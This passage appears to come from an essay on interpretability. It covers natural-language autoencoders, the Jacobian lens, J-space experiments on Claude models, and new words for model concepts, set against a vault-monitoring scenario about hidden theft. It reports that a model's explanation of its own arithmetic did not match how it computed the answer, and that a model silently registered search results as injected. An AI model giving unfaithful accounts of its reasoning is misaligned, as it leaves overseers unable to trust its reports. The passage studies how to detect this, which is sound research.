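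The captured part doesn't have to consist of familiar concepts either. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the model's own earlier layers, so it may compute many of the same variables when it reads the text. Suppose the model has the variable that Pierucci and colleagues imagined, which responds both to deceptive promises and to deceptive cadences in music. The verbaliser might write "a piece of music that avoids its expected ending". This text could activate the variable in the reconstructor and produce an excellent score, but a human reader would learn only about the music.

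Rewording the texts, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly. That is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. But it doesn't rule out cases like the music example, since a French description of the cadence could activate the same variable.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that is ready to be put into words. They used the Jacobian lens, which the earlier comparison between models also relied on. A small change to the activations at layer ℓ and position t affects the final-layer activations at that position and later ones. The lens averages these effects:

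J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts. To read a list of activations h, the researcher computes

softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm rescales the numbers and W is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for every token. The output is a ranked list of tokens that the activations dispose the model to produce, now or later. A change might make "France" more likely in one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt, and averaging removes most such effects.

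For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model had been using "spider" as an intermediate step to reach its answer.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these vectors are typically active at once. The J-space is the part of the activations that a small combination of the vectors can reproduce. Its share of the variance differs between layers but never exceeds 10%. However, share of variance is a poor measure of importance. When researchers split concepts' representations into the parts inside and outside the J-space, the inside part had a median of 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's brought the new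 concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder. So the variance that a Natural Language Autoencoder misses could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

Some tasks don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and exchanged the vectors for "Spanish" and "French":

| Task | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
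|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

They also removed the ten most active vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was likely to produce next. The model still wrote fluently and judged whether sentences were grammatical about as well as before. But when they used the largest range of layers, its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero, and its translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

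### Grammar that a model uses without naming

One experiment tested a linguistic category directly by giving Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to supply that word, the model produced "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens's top ten tokens anywhere in the passage. When asked for the next word's part of speech, the model produced "adjective", and related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. The results for past tense followed the same pattern.

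A category can thus shape a model's output even when the model is not likely to output the category's name. A part-of-speech probe might decode such a category from activations where the Jacobian lens shows no trace of it. The model can still report the category, since a single question was enough to make the name appear.

The evidence that the model uses "adjective" as a category is indirect. Gurnee and colleagues infer this use from the model's suitable next word, but the model may have relied on narrower cues that together favour adjectives. Kulmizev and Nivre gave a similar warning about syntax in general. Deleting part-of-speech information from BERT, a much older model, harmed its predictions, which is more direct evidence of use. The lens could also have missed a representation of the category that doesn't line up with the token "adjective".

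In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare these results with their theory of the human brain, in which most processing is automatic and a small part becomes available for speech and flexible reasoning. They think the adjective experiment shows the same information moving from an automatic form to an accessible one on demand. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the reported label comes from whatever guided the prediction. The model could have worked out the part of speech anew from the sentence, using what it learned from grammar books.

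Dehaene and Naccache themselves give a reason for caution, citing earlier research at Anthropic in which a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had done so. They compare this to people who invent reasons for what they have just done. In elicitation, such an answer would resemble the human simulator's, because it would reflect how people explain such things rather than the variable the model had used.

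The lens has a vector for every token in the vocabulary, so it can't show that a concept is missing. A high score for "diamond" means that the activations make the model more likely to produce that word. The reason could be a diamond in the vault, or a camera image that would make people say there was one. The lens has still revealed judgments that a model didn't state. When Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, it ignored them without comment, while "fake" and "injection" appeared near the top of the lens's rankings.

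Concepts without a single-token name are harder to see. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect, and a more unusual concept might be spread over many. At some positions, the researchers can't make sense of the top words and don't know whether they are noise, meaningful content they have failed to recognise, or concepts with no single-token name.

### New words for model concepts

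*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for models' concepts. This would at least remove the assumption that a description has to use existing words.

Suppose researchers find a variable in the SmartVault predictor that behaves consistently but fits no familiar description, and they call it "glim". They can discuss glim, record which plans change it and reject those plans as a precaution. In Pierucci and colleagues' terms, the researchers have identified the variable but not interpreted it. To interpret it, people would have to learn when the word applies. The experience of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves suggests that people can sometimes learn an unfamiliar concept from examples.

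If "glim" tracks thefts that are perfectly hidden from the camera, though, people couldn't learn what it means from camera footage. They would need examples where the theft was later discovered, such as when an insurer found an empty pedestal.
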